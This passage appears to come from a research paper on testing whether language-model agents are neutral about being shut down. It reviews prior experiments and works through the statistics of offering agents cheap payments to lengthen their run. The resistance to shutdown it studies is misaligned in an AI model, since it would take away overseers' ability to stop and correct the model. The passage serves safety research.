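The overseer prompts of Cullen and colleagues come closest to this test, because influence has a price at both lengths. But influence also raised the expected number of coins, so a model might choose it just for the coins. The prompts also included no offer to pay for nothing, so the result can't distinguish a preference for a longer run from random answers. Cullen and colleagues leave proper tests with uncertain outcomes to future work. Thornley and colleagues also plan to test whether today's language-model agents follow the principle against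 paying, and whether trained agents stay neutral when a button delays shutdown only some of the time.

Such a test can be small, since an agent that pays 22 percent of the time would refuse twenty offers in a row less than 1 percent of the time. The price matters more than the number of offers. An agent whose shocks to the lengths have a scale of 0.1 would almost never pay 1 to raise the chance of a long run from 10 to 90 percent, so it would look neutral. At a price of 0.01, the same agent would pay 47 percent of the time. The test therefore has to include very low prices, which matter most for safety because a capable agent may have to give up very little to resist shutdown.
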